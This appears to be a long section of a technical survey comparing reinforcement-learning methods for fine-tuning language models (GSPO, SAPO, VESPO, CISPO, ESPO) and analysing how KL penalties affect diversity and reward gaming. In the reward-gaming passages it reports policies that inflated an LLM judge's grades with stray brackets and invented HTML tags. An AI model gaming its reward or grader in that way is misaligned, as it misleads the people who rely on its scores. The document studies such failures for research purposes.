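Zheng and colleagues, who proposed whole-response weights, also ran the first large test of them. They began with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and made four updates per batch of responses. They compared GSPO with GRPO on AIME 2024, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and a rating for contest problems from CodeForces. GRPO had routing replay and a carefully tuned clipping range, while GSPO ran without replay. For the same compute, GSPO scored higher on all three, and its training remained stable. They published these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

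Gao and colleagues, from the same team, later ran a similar comparison with SAPO added. They again fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four updates per batch, and took the settings for the older methods from earlier work by Zheng and others. SAPO did best on three sets of competition problems. GSPO and GRPO with replay both collapsed early in training, whereas the first paper had presented GSPO as stable. The starting checkpoints and training problems may have differed between the two experiments. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that any of the three methods may eventually become unstable, and claim only that SAPO stays stable longer.

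A second comparison involved training a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics, code, logic and image tasks, with two updates per batch. SAPO again outperformed both competing methods at equal compute. These results are also presented as curves.

### VESPO's tests, from fresh to very stale

Shen and colleagues published the most detailed numbers. They trained three models on mathematics for 1,500 updates each, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and varied how many updates they made per batch. At 64 updates per batch, a model generates new responses only about 23 times in the whole run. The mathematics scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The code scores are the share of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over three benchmarks.

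| Model and updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 8 updates | 26.8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8 updates | 54.6 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, 4 updates | 54.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, 8 updates | 57.0 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, 16 updates | 51.1 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, 32 updates | 52.4 | 50.0 | 20.9 | 64.5 |
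| Qwen3 30B, 64 updates | 48.6 | 47.6 | 16.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, code | 60.9 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 63.0 |

VESPO, a sequence-level method, is first or tied for first in every row. On the 30B model at 8 updates, it scored 10.9 points more than GSPO, the best of the other three. But a separate table in the paper includes BAPO, a token-level method that adjusts PPO's clipping limits during training. BAPO scored 63.6 under the same conditions, so VESPO's lead over the best rival was 6.4 points.

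That separate table also complicates any simple claim about which level does better. The other two methods in it, TOPR and CISPO, tied for last with 48.7. TOPR caps a length-normalised whole-response weight for bad answers, while CISPO caps token weights.

GSPO and GRPO differ most directly in whether they apply the weight and the cutoff to whole sequences (GSPO) or to individual tokens (GRPO). On the 30B model, GSPO leads by 2 to 7 points at up to 16 updates per batch and trails by 1 to 2 points at 32 and 64. Chen, Ban and Hsieh, who compared the two methods independently in their ReSPO paper, also found GRPO about one point ahead at 32 updates. GSPO's narrow cutoff may be discarding too much data by then. The two methods are even on the 3B Llama model, and GRPO leads by 1.2 points on code.

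### SSPO's two tables

SSPO puts token-level gates inside a whole-response weight. Glazyrina and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They limited responses to 512 tokens and refreshed the sampling model every two updates.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 56.6 | 10.0 |
| GRPO | 84.5 | 64.2 | 10.0 |
| SAPO | 82.8 | 58.6 | 10.0 |
| GMPO | 88.8 | 65.0 | 13.3 |
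| SSPO, gate without a temperature | 88.9 | 63.8 | 16.7 |
| SSPO, best gate | 91.6 | 66.6 | 20.0 |

The two methods that use a whole-response weight, GMPO and SSPO, beat both token-level methods. The gaps on AIME look large because the test has only 30 problems, each attempted once. The best SSPO run solved six, GMPO four and GRPO three.

The search for settings also favoured SSPO. Its five gates and their temperatures gave nine configurations, while each rival had three. The gate with no temperature to tune roughly tied with GMPO, which suggests that the geometric mean accounts for more of the gain than the soft gates do. Even so, the seven-point gap between SSPO and GRPO on GSM8K is surprisingly large, given that half of the updates used fresh samples, on which the methods' token weights are identical.

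The second table extends the comparison to three Qwen3 models, on mathematics and on writing code to carry out tasks. SSPO scores highest in most columns. For example, the 30B model solves 32.9% of the coding tasks when trained with SSPO, compared with 28.9% for GSPO, 24.0% for SAPO and 17.0% for GRPO. On the 14B model, GSPO scores highest on MATH-500 and on coding.

These numbers are weak evidence. In their limitations section, Glazyrina and colleagues call the larger-model comparison "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings". They add that their measured experiments cover a single mathematics set-up, and the table doesn't show which rows come from finished runs. The AIME scores also don't fit the evaluation they describe. With one deterministic attempt at each of 30 problems, an average over three training runs must be a multiple of 1.11 points. SSPO's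 score of 28.3 on the 8B model is not a multiple of 1.11, so either the evaluation was different or some of the figures are estimates.

### A scaling study from outside

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared loss functions that other groups had invented. The study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems during training and fitted a curve to it:

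$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $R_\infty$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches during training. The model makes half of its gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger exponent $B$ means accuracy rises more steeply. Comparing ceilings guards against the common mistake of preferring a method that learns fast early on and then stalls.

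The contestants were GSPO and two token-level methods. DAPO is a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. CISPO comes from the MiniMax-M1 language model, whose developers concluded in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that clipping was the main reason their model learned poorly. CISPO caps the token weight at a constant $c$ but never removes a token's gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \min(\rho_t, c)\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

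If the probability of a rare token in a good answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the token's ratio is 2. DAPO drops the token, whereas CISPO with $c = 5$ keeps it with a weight of 2.

On an 8-billion-parameter dense model, the sequence-level method GSPO and the token-level method CISPO both reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO, which is also token-level. CISPO finished slightly ahead of GSPO.

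Most of DAPO's disadvantage disappeared when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and replaced its parts one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each variant. With DAPO in place of CISPO, performance climbed more slowly ($B$ of 1.77 instead of 2.01) but reached about the same ceiling. One likely reason is numerical precision. In the earlier experiments, computing the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and they report that this fix helps GRPO and DAPO in particular. Rounding error in the ratios may therefore explain a good part of what looked like a flaw in token-level clipping.

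GSPO's published clipping limits did not work well in this system, but limits about ten times as wide did. The system computed the ratio directly against the generating software's probabilities. The mismatch between those and the training software's probabilities can by itself exceed the published limits, so a wider range was probably necessary. Within the right order of magnitude, the exact limits barely affected GSPO's results. CISPO was equally insensitive to its cap, with values of 4, 5 and 8 giving similar results. DAPO's performance ceiling, however, changed with its upper clipping limit.

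GSPO's larger problem was that several of its runs became unstable and diverged midway. On the 8B model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this, but on Llama-4 Scout, a large mixture-of-experts model, the instability kept returning. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug and found none. CISPO trained both models without this instability, in one case for 100,000 GPU-hours.

A smaller comparison by users of these methods also favours CISPO. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) trained dialogue models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to decide what to ask a person and when to stop asking. It used GRPO as its main method and tried GSPO and CISPO as alternatives. After 385 steps, CISPO was best at learning what to ask and about equal to GRPO at learning when to stop.

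### Same method, opposite results

Three of these methods have been stable in some hands and unstable in others:

| Method | Trained stably for | Collapsed or diverged for |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | Zheng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues; Khatri and colleagues; Shen and colleagues, at step 1,200 with 4 updates per batch |
| SAPO | Gao and colleagues | Glazyrina and colleagues; Shen and colleagues, with many updates per batch |
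| CISPO | Khatri and colleagues | Shen and colleagues, at step 280 with 8 updates per batch |

The results for SAPO conflict mostly because the experiments differed in how stale the samples were. Its inventors made two or four updates per batch. At four updates, Shen and colleagues also found it well ahead, scoring 65.2 against 59.9 for GSPO and 54.0 for GRPO. SAPO collapsed on the mixture-of-experts model when the samples were staler, but on the dense 8B model it tied for first even at eight updates.

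Tuning may explain much of the rest. Shen and colleagues used SAPO's published temperatures of about 1, whereas Denisov, Glazyrina and colleagues got their best results at 10 or more, which makes the gate narrower. Nobody has tested SAPO with a gate that narrow at 64 updates per batch. In the SSPO comparison, SAPO's two temperatures seem to have been swapped, so that result is weak evidence about the method.

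The CISPO experiments differed in several ways. In the scaling study, training ran at most eight updates ahead of generation, the generating machines received new weights after every update, and the final layer was computed in 32-bit precision. Shen and colleagues generated a full batch, made eight updates on it, and don't list the precision fix among their settings. CISPO has no cutoff to stop updates from a token whose probability has moved too far, and MiniRL training on a similar 30B model also collapsed when the researchers reused samples without clipping. CISPO may therefore depend more than the other methods on nearly fresh samples and accurate probabilities. This is a guess, but repeating the failed run with the precision fix could test it with little extra work.

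### How large a lead is convincing?

Competition problems dominate many of these averages. AIME has 30 problems a year, and trying each one 32 times averages out the luck of a single attempt but not the luck of which problems are in the test. If the gap between two models varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average gap over 30 problems has a standard error of 5.5 points. VESPO's leads over GSPO on the 30B model, 16 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025, are well above that, but most of the other leads in this section are not.

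In the same two runs, VESPO and GSPO tied on MATH-500, both scoring 84.8 on its 500 problems. These problems are easier, so they may not reveal a difference in ability, but the headline gap of 10.9 points still comes from only 100 competition questions.

Variation between training runs is harder to judge because few teams repeat their runs. Shen and colleagues report one run per setting. Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times and found that the estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Chen, Ban and Hsieh repeated only their own method. Neither set of repeats includes a method that sometimes collapses. One run of such a method is weak evidence of how often it fails, and Khatri and colleagues saw GSPO fail in some runs and not in others.

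The way checkpoints were chosen also slightly favours stable methods. Shen and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves. If 15 checkpoints were equally good and each measured average had a random error of 1 point, the best would look about 1.7 points better than it was. A run that stays near its peak has more checkpoints that could get a high score by luck than one that collapses early.

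The same procedure can also hide a collapse. SAPO's run on code collapsed around step 1,250, yet SAPO came second in the table because an earlier checkpoint had done well. That score is fair for a developer who monitors training and keeps the best model, but the collapse would matter more to someone who needs a run to continue for months.

The baselines were not equally tuned either. Shen and colleagues gave each rival its published settings, which other teams had chosen for other software and other amounts of staleness, whereas VESPO's constants came from experiments in its own set-up. This can matter a lot, since GSPO's published limits were off by a factor of ten in the scaling study. VESPO also beat GRPO and GSPO in the ReSPO tests, which are better evidence because its competitors ran them.

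GSPO, SAPO, SSPO, VESPO and Sequence-Level PPO each came first or tied for first overall in their inventors' own tests. This pattern can arise without fraud, because people adjust a new method until it works in their own system and publish it if it outperforms the alternatives.

### Diffusion language models

The case for sequence-level methods is strongest for models that do not generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a response of only blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Such a model does not readily provide the probability of a token given the tokens before it, which PPO and GRPO need for every ratio.

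It does provide a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate it, the software hides a random number $l$ of the $T$ tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden ones, and multiplies the sum by $T/l$. For a response of two tokens, the average of this estimate is

$$\tfrac12\big[\log p(y_1) + \log p(y_2|y_1)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\log p(y_2) + \log p(y_1|y_2)\big]$$

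This is the average log-probability over the two possible writing orders. The first token's share is $\tfrac12[\log p(y_1) + \log p(y_1|y_2)]$, which is not the log-probability of any single choice the model makes. The bound therefore makes sense for the whole response but not for one token.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* builds a method called ESPO on this. It uses GSPO's formula with the difference between two ELBOs in place of the log-ratio:

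$$s = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{T}\big(\mathrm{ELBO}_{\theta}(y|x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{old}}(y|x)\big)\Big)$$

Without the division by $T$, the ratios were too extreme to use. The weight is still an approximation, because the two bounds can fall short of the true log-probabilities by different amounts.

An experiment on Sudoku puzzles varied the level and the probability estimate separately. With the mean-field estimate, which predicts each token from the prompt alone, the model failed to learn effectively at either level. With the ELBO, training on token ratios worked at first and then collapsed, while training on the whole response was fast and remained stable. The experiment covers only one task, but it is a cleaner test of the level than most of the comparisons above because the estimate stays the same while the level changes.

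The table compares ESPO with two earlier methods, d1 (which uses token ratios with the mean-field estimate) and wd1, on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. The scores are averages over three response lengths.

| Task | Before training | d1 | wd1 | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
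| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |

ESPO's gains are small in mathematics and very large on Countdown and Sudoku, where one wrong entry makes the whole answer wrong. Its lead also depends on the model. On Dream, another diffusion model, ESPO scored 71.8 on Sudoku and d1 scored 61.7. These results don't carry over directly to ordinary language models, whose token probabilities can be computed exactly. In those models, a token ratio is at worst an incomplete correction for a sample drawn from an earlier version of the model, while in a diffusion model it may not be a ratio of probabilities.

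### What developers use

Developers have used both sequence-level and token-level methods to train released models. Zheng and colleagues used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models of July 2025. Later that year, the same team trained its Qwen3-VL vision-language models with the token-level SAPO, using only two updates per batch. That is well within the range where SAPO does well in all tests except the SSPO comparison. MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO and no KL penalty. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's recipe used GRPO, and Mistral's Magistral used a close relative of DAPO and continuously sent model weights to the machines generating responses. Of these methods, only GSPO weights whole responses.

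*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a safety paper, also used CISPO, replacing the GRPO of an earlier study. The researchers considered CISPO more tolerant of the staleness caused by generating responses and training at the same time, and of the noise from storing the model's weights in 4 bits. Unlike MiniMax, they kept a KL penalty towards the reference model, starting at $\beta = 0.05$ and adjusting $\beta$ during training.

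There is less experimental evidence for systems that act over many turns. GSPO's inventors published no test of GSPO-token, their variant for such systems. The dialogue system in *Grounded in Reality* uses GRPO, even though CISPO did better in its developers' own comparison.

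## Does the soft constraint preserve diversity and prevent reward gaming?

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy reduces both diversity loss and reward gaming, but it doesn't fully prevent either. Even a policy that maximises the penalised objective can give almost the same answer every time. The penalty also limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't correct the flaw. Many developers now train without the penalty when a reliable checker supplies the reward.

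### How narrow the target can be

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues study the target distribution through the odds between two responses, which equal the reference odds multiplied by $e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$.

Suppose a theorem has two correct proofs. The reference policy writes the standard proof 20% of the time and an unusual one 0.02% of the time, and its other attempts fail. A checker gives both proofs a reward of 1, so the odds of the standard proof over the unusual one stay at 1,000 to 1 for every $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the target writes the standard proof 99.9% of the time. Someone who draws 100 answers from it has about a 10% chance of seeing the unusual one.

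Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy but have rewards of 1 and 0.9. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer is $e^{100}$ (about $3 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely under the target. A reward model can easily be wrong by 0.1, so an error in the scores may determine which of the two answers gets almost all the probability. An entropy bonus has the same problem, because its target also depends exponentially on the reward.

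When the better answer is also the less likely one, $\beta$ determines which one dominates. In one of their simulations, the answer with reward 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy as the answer with reward 1. The formula predicts equal probabilities at $\beta = 0.25/\log 6.7 \approx 0.13$, and the trained policy's more likely answer did change between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Under the formula, the odds stay within 3 to 1 either way only for $\beta$ between about 0.08 and 0.31.

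*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* correctly proves that if the reference policy can produce every response, so can the target. It concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse, but the proof only guarantees that each response has a nonzero probability. That probability could be as small as $10^{-43}$, and a response that unlikely would almost never be sampled.

### Changing the reward to widen the target

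GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good but unlikely responses. A response counts as good if its reward reaches a chosen threshold. In each batch, MARA takes the good response with the highest reference probability as an anchor $z$, and gives every good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

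Other responses keep their rewards. $\pi_0(y)$ now cancels in the formula for the target, so all good responses get the same probability. In the running example at $\beta = 0.5$, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.35. The target changes from 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25 to 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40.

In the first test of MARA, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

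On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in its training, against 1.28 for RLOO and 1.32 for GRPO. A version of MARA with the opposite KL penalty scored 1.60. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 with RLOO to 4.14 with MARA and 4.62 with the opposite penalty, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is suggestive. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, without a clear gain in structural variety.

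Giving every good response equal probability also has a drawback. Far more correct responses are long and oddly worded than short and plain, and a checker that tests only the final answer accepts them all. MARA's ideal target therefore resembles the uniform prior from the second section, restricted to text that passes the check. The incentive to produce unlikely responses is weak when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.001$, a response $e^{50}$ times less likely than the anchor gains only 0.05.

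*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 have probabilities of 53% and 47%. A KL penalty can then keep the policy near the reference policy without also having to counteract collapse.

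### Diversity lost during training

In the number experiment, the target keeps the original odds between 1 and 2 when their rewards are equal. Some runs still collapsed to 2, the less likely number, so the training process must have caused the collapse. SPO also had a higher pass@10 than PPO with the same target, which suggests that the algorithm matters.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse this process in a small planning task. They trained a one-layer network to find routes between pairs of points in a 100-point graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid route. Without a KL penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. It then kept losing variety until it produced only one route per pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell.

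Their proof explains why. Suppose two next steps are valid and equally likely. Training raises the probability of whichever step is sampled, so the next sample is more likely to repeat it. The scores behind the two probabilities do not change on average, but random fluctuations tend to push the policy towards one step. The proof assumes that correct routes receive a reward of 1 and that there is no baseline. With a group-mean baseline, a group of correct answers has zero advantage, so this drift would stop at perfect accuracy, though diversity can still fall before then.

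With a KL penalty, the network kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training pairs. The penalty stopped valid steps that the original network rarely took from disappearing, but also from becoming common. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why published results conflict, since the penalty helps when the starting model is capable and limits improvement when it is weak.

Larger models can lose variety quickly. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma 4 model without a KL penalty to write database queries, and the model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. Accuracy then levelled off. A small penalty that faded during training slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

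However, entropy alone is a poor measure of this damage. If the running example's reference policy loses only its wrong answer, its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.64. A policy that gives A 0.35, B 0.65 and C nothing has almost the same entropy, 0.65, but has lost a correct answer and is still wrong 35% of the time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore measures how many meaningfully different correct solutions remain. It calls the loss of such solutions harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. In its comparison, the Clip-Cov method ended with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy.

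Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the common finding that accuracy on one attempt rises while success over many attempts falls. They blame the field's focus on reverse KL and conclude that a better choice of divergence can make reasoning models more diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues find that $\beta$, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities matter more than which divergence is used. *SAGE* instead uses signals such as the policy's uncertainty to change the reference model that the penalty pulls the policy towards, because an ordinary reference can reinforce methods that are already dominant.

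### Does the penalty prevent reward gaming?

Reward gaming, or overoptimisation, happens when training raises the measured reward without improving what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

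$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and training beyond that point does harm.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference model, but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings. They also found that PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift from the reference model and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They could not explain this difference.

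*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Building the KL constraint into the loss therefore does not prevent reward overoptimisation.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with three kinds of reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For grade-school mathematics, the reward came from either a checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded responses from 1 to 5. For general instructions, the reward came from a reward model, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the results. The table gives accuracy for mathematics and win rates for instructions, all in per cent.

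| Qwen2.5 model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, checker | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, checker | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| 0.5B, reward model | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B, reward model | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
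| 3B, reward model | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The penalty is more useful when the policy can easily game the reward. With a checker, the penalty lowered accuracy on the smaller model and made little difference on the larger one. With the language-model judge, unpenalised policies learned to get high grades by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's true accuracy fell to 1.9%. The penalty prevented most of this damage.

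The instruction results also suggest that the penalty does more than stop training early, because it added 4 to 9 points in runs that already used early stopping. But the researchers tuned the penalty strength for each model, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well.

Gradient regularisation, their own method, subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the reward gradient, $\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$, from the objective and does not tie the policy to any earlier model. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward. Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so for text the main evidence is the experiments. The method could lead a policy to a wrong answer if the reward is flat around it.

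### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a larger $\beta$ can fail completely as a defence against a flawed reward. They write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the errors make $U$ heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

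The proof moves a little probability to extremely high-scoring responses. For a threshold $t$, it raises the share of responses that score above $t$ from $q$ to $p = 10/t$. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of roughly $p\log(p/q) - p$. The table compares a heavy tail, $q = t^{-3}$, with an exponential one, $q = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
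|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as the responses become rarer and more extreme. In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from the original distribution, so the policy is hardly more useful than before. Multiplying $\beta$ by 1,000 would not help, because a higher threshold could make the penalty small again. The sum $Z$ from the second section is infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted target does not exist.

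Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value grows without limit under the optimal policy as $\beta$ approaches zero, if the true value has no upper limit and the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. But they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice.

In tests of two open reward models, the scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A search for adversarial text also found nothing that would raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

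The theorem therefore describes a possible failure that these reward models do not seem to have. A reward with modest upper and lower limits, such as a checker's 0 or 1, avoids it. Training might also never find the dangerous policies, since a policy cannot learn from responses it never samples. But the theorem does show that a KL penalty does not make every reward safe to optimise.

### Penalties that grow faster

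The KL penalty is weak at the extremes because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big] - 1$$

If a response is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its log-ratio contributes 6.9 to the KL average, while the ratio contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared one. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared cost is about $100t$, so it rises from 10,000 to 100 million as the KL cost falls towards zero. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

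$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \leq \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(U)}$$

If the reward has finite variance under the reference, a policy that stays close to the reference by this measure can gain only a little reward, real or false. Some heavy-tailed reward distributions have infinite variance, and the protection fails for them too.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments and found that chi-squared often prevented reward gaming better, including in training on human preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds theoretical guarantees on how much data a chi-squared method needs, for both a DPO-like algorithm and ordinary reinforcement learning.

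The stronger penalty also discourages legitimate learning. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it every time has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 but a chi-squared divergence of at least 999. For long responses, the ratio inside the average is also as unstable as the sequence weight $W$. These drawbacks may matter less for short replies scored by a reward model than for long reasoning.

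*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes another case where the KL penalty is too weak. A model loses points for wrong answers and scores zero if it declines to answer. If the reference declines 20% of the time, a policy that always declines has a KL divergence of only $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. If the reference's average score is −0.3, always declining has a higher penalised reward than the reference at any $\beta$ below 0.19. Training can get stuck near the policy that always declines, because the gradients of the reward and the penalty are both nearly zero there. The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, is infinite for a policy that never answers, but using it as the penalty generally leaves more probability on wrong answers.

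### Training without a reference penalty

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo trained without one on problems with checkable answers. The Kimi developers kept the penalty for such problems to stabilise training.

A reliable checker removes much of the original reason for the penalty, since a correct answer stays correct however far the policy moves. The penalty can also hold back useful changes. If a model learns a new style of reasoning that adds 0.01 to the KL divergence per token, the total over a 10,000-token response is 100. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is then 1, which cancels a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*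 (2026) argues that even with an imperfect reward, KL is a last resort and correcting the reward is a more direct remedy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at $\beta = 0$ the objective does not depend on the original model, so the policy can forget earlier skills. The only remaining limits on drift come from the training process. Training starts from the original model and takes small steps. It reinforces only responses that some recent policy produced, and with a group baseline it stops learning from problems that the policy always solves. Clipping or a gate slows the drift away from the original model but, as the first section showed, does not stop it.

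These limits do not always keep training stable. The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues also needed a penalty, though a $\beta$ of only 0.005 was enough. So a penalty towards $\pi_0$ can help with stale samples, although it does not correct the importance weights. It may simply make the policy change more slowly.

### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but occasionally replace the reference with the current policy. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia researchers did this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They set $\beta$ to 0.0001 and reset both the reference and the optimiser's internal state when test scores stalled or fell. One reset reversed a sharp decline in coding scores. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

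They argue that dropping the penalty makes sense mostly for raw pretrained models, and that staying near their own starting model was useful because it could already reason coherently. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of resets, because some resets coincided with changes to the training data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt. The penalty was also tiny. At $\beta = 0.0001$, a log-ratio of 100 for a whole response gives a penalty of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues likewise updated the reference during training and gained up to 6 points over DAPO on competition problems, but they also changed the objective and the importance weights.

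Ackermann and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on summarising Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold judge. Adding resets to GRPO with a KL penalty raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1% to 70.2% on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the resets made no real difference (82.5% and 82.0%).

In theory, resets should only lower $\beta$, as an earlier section showed, yet no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched the resets on the Pythia model. They attribute the gain to the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next round began with a more reliable reward signal. They therefore recommend waiting for a while after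 the reward stops rising before each reset. The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from one model. Ten such rounds would also still weaken the long-run constraint tenfold.
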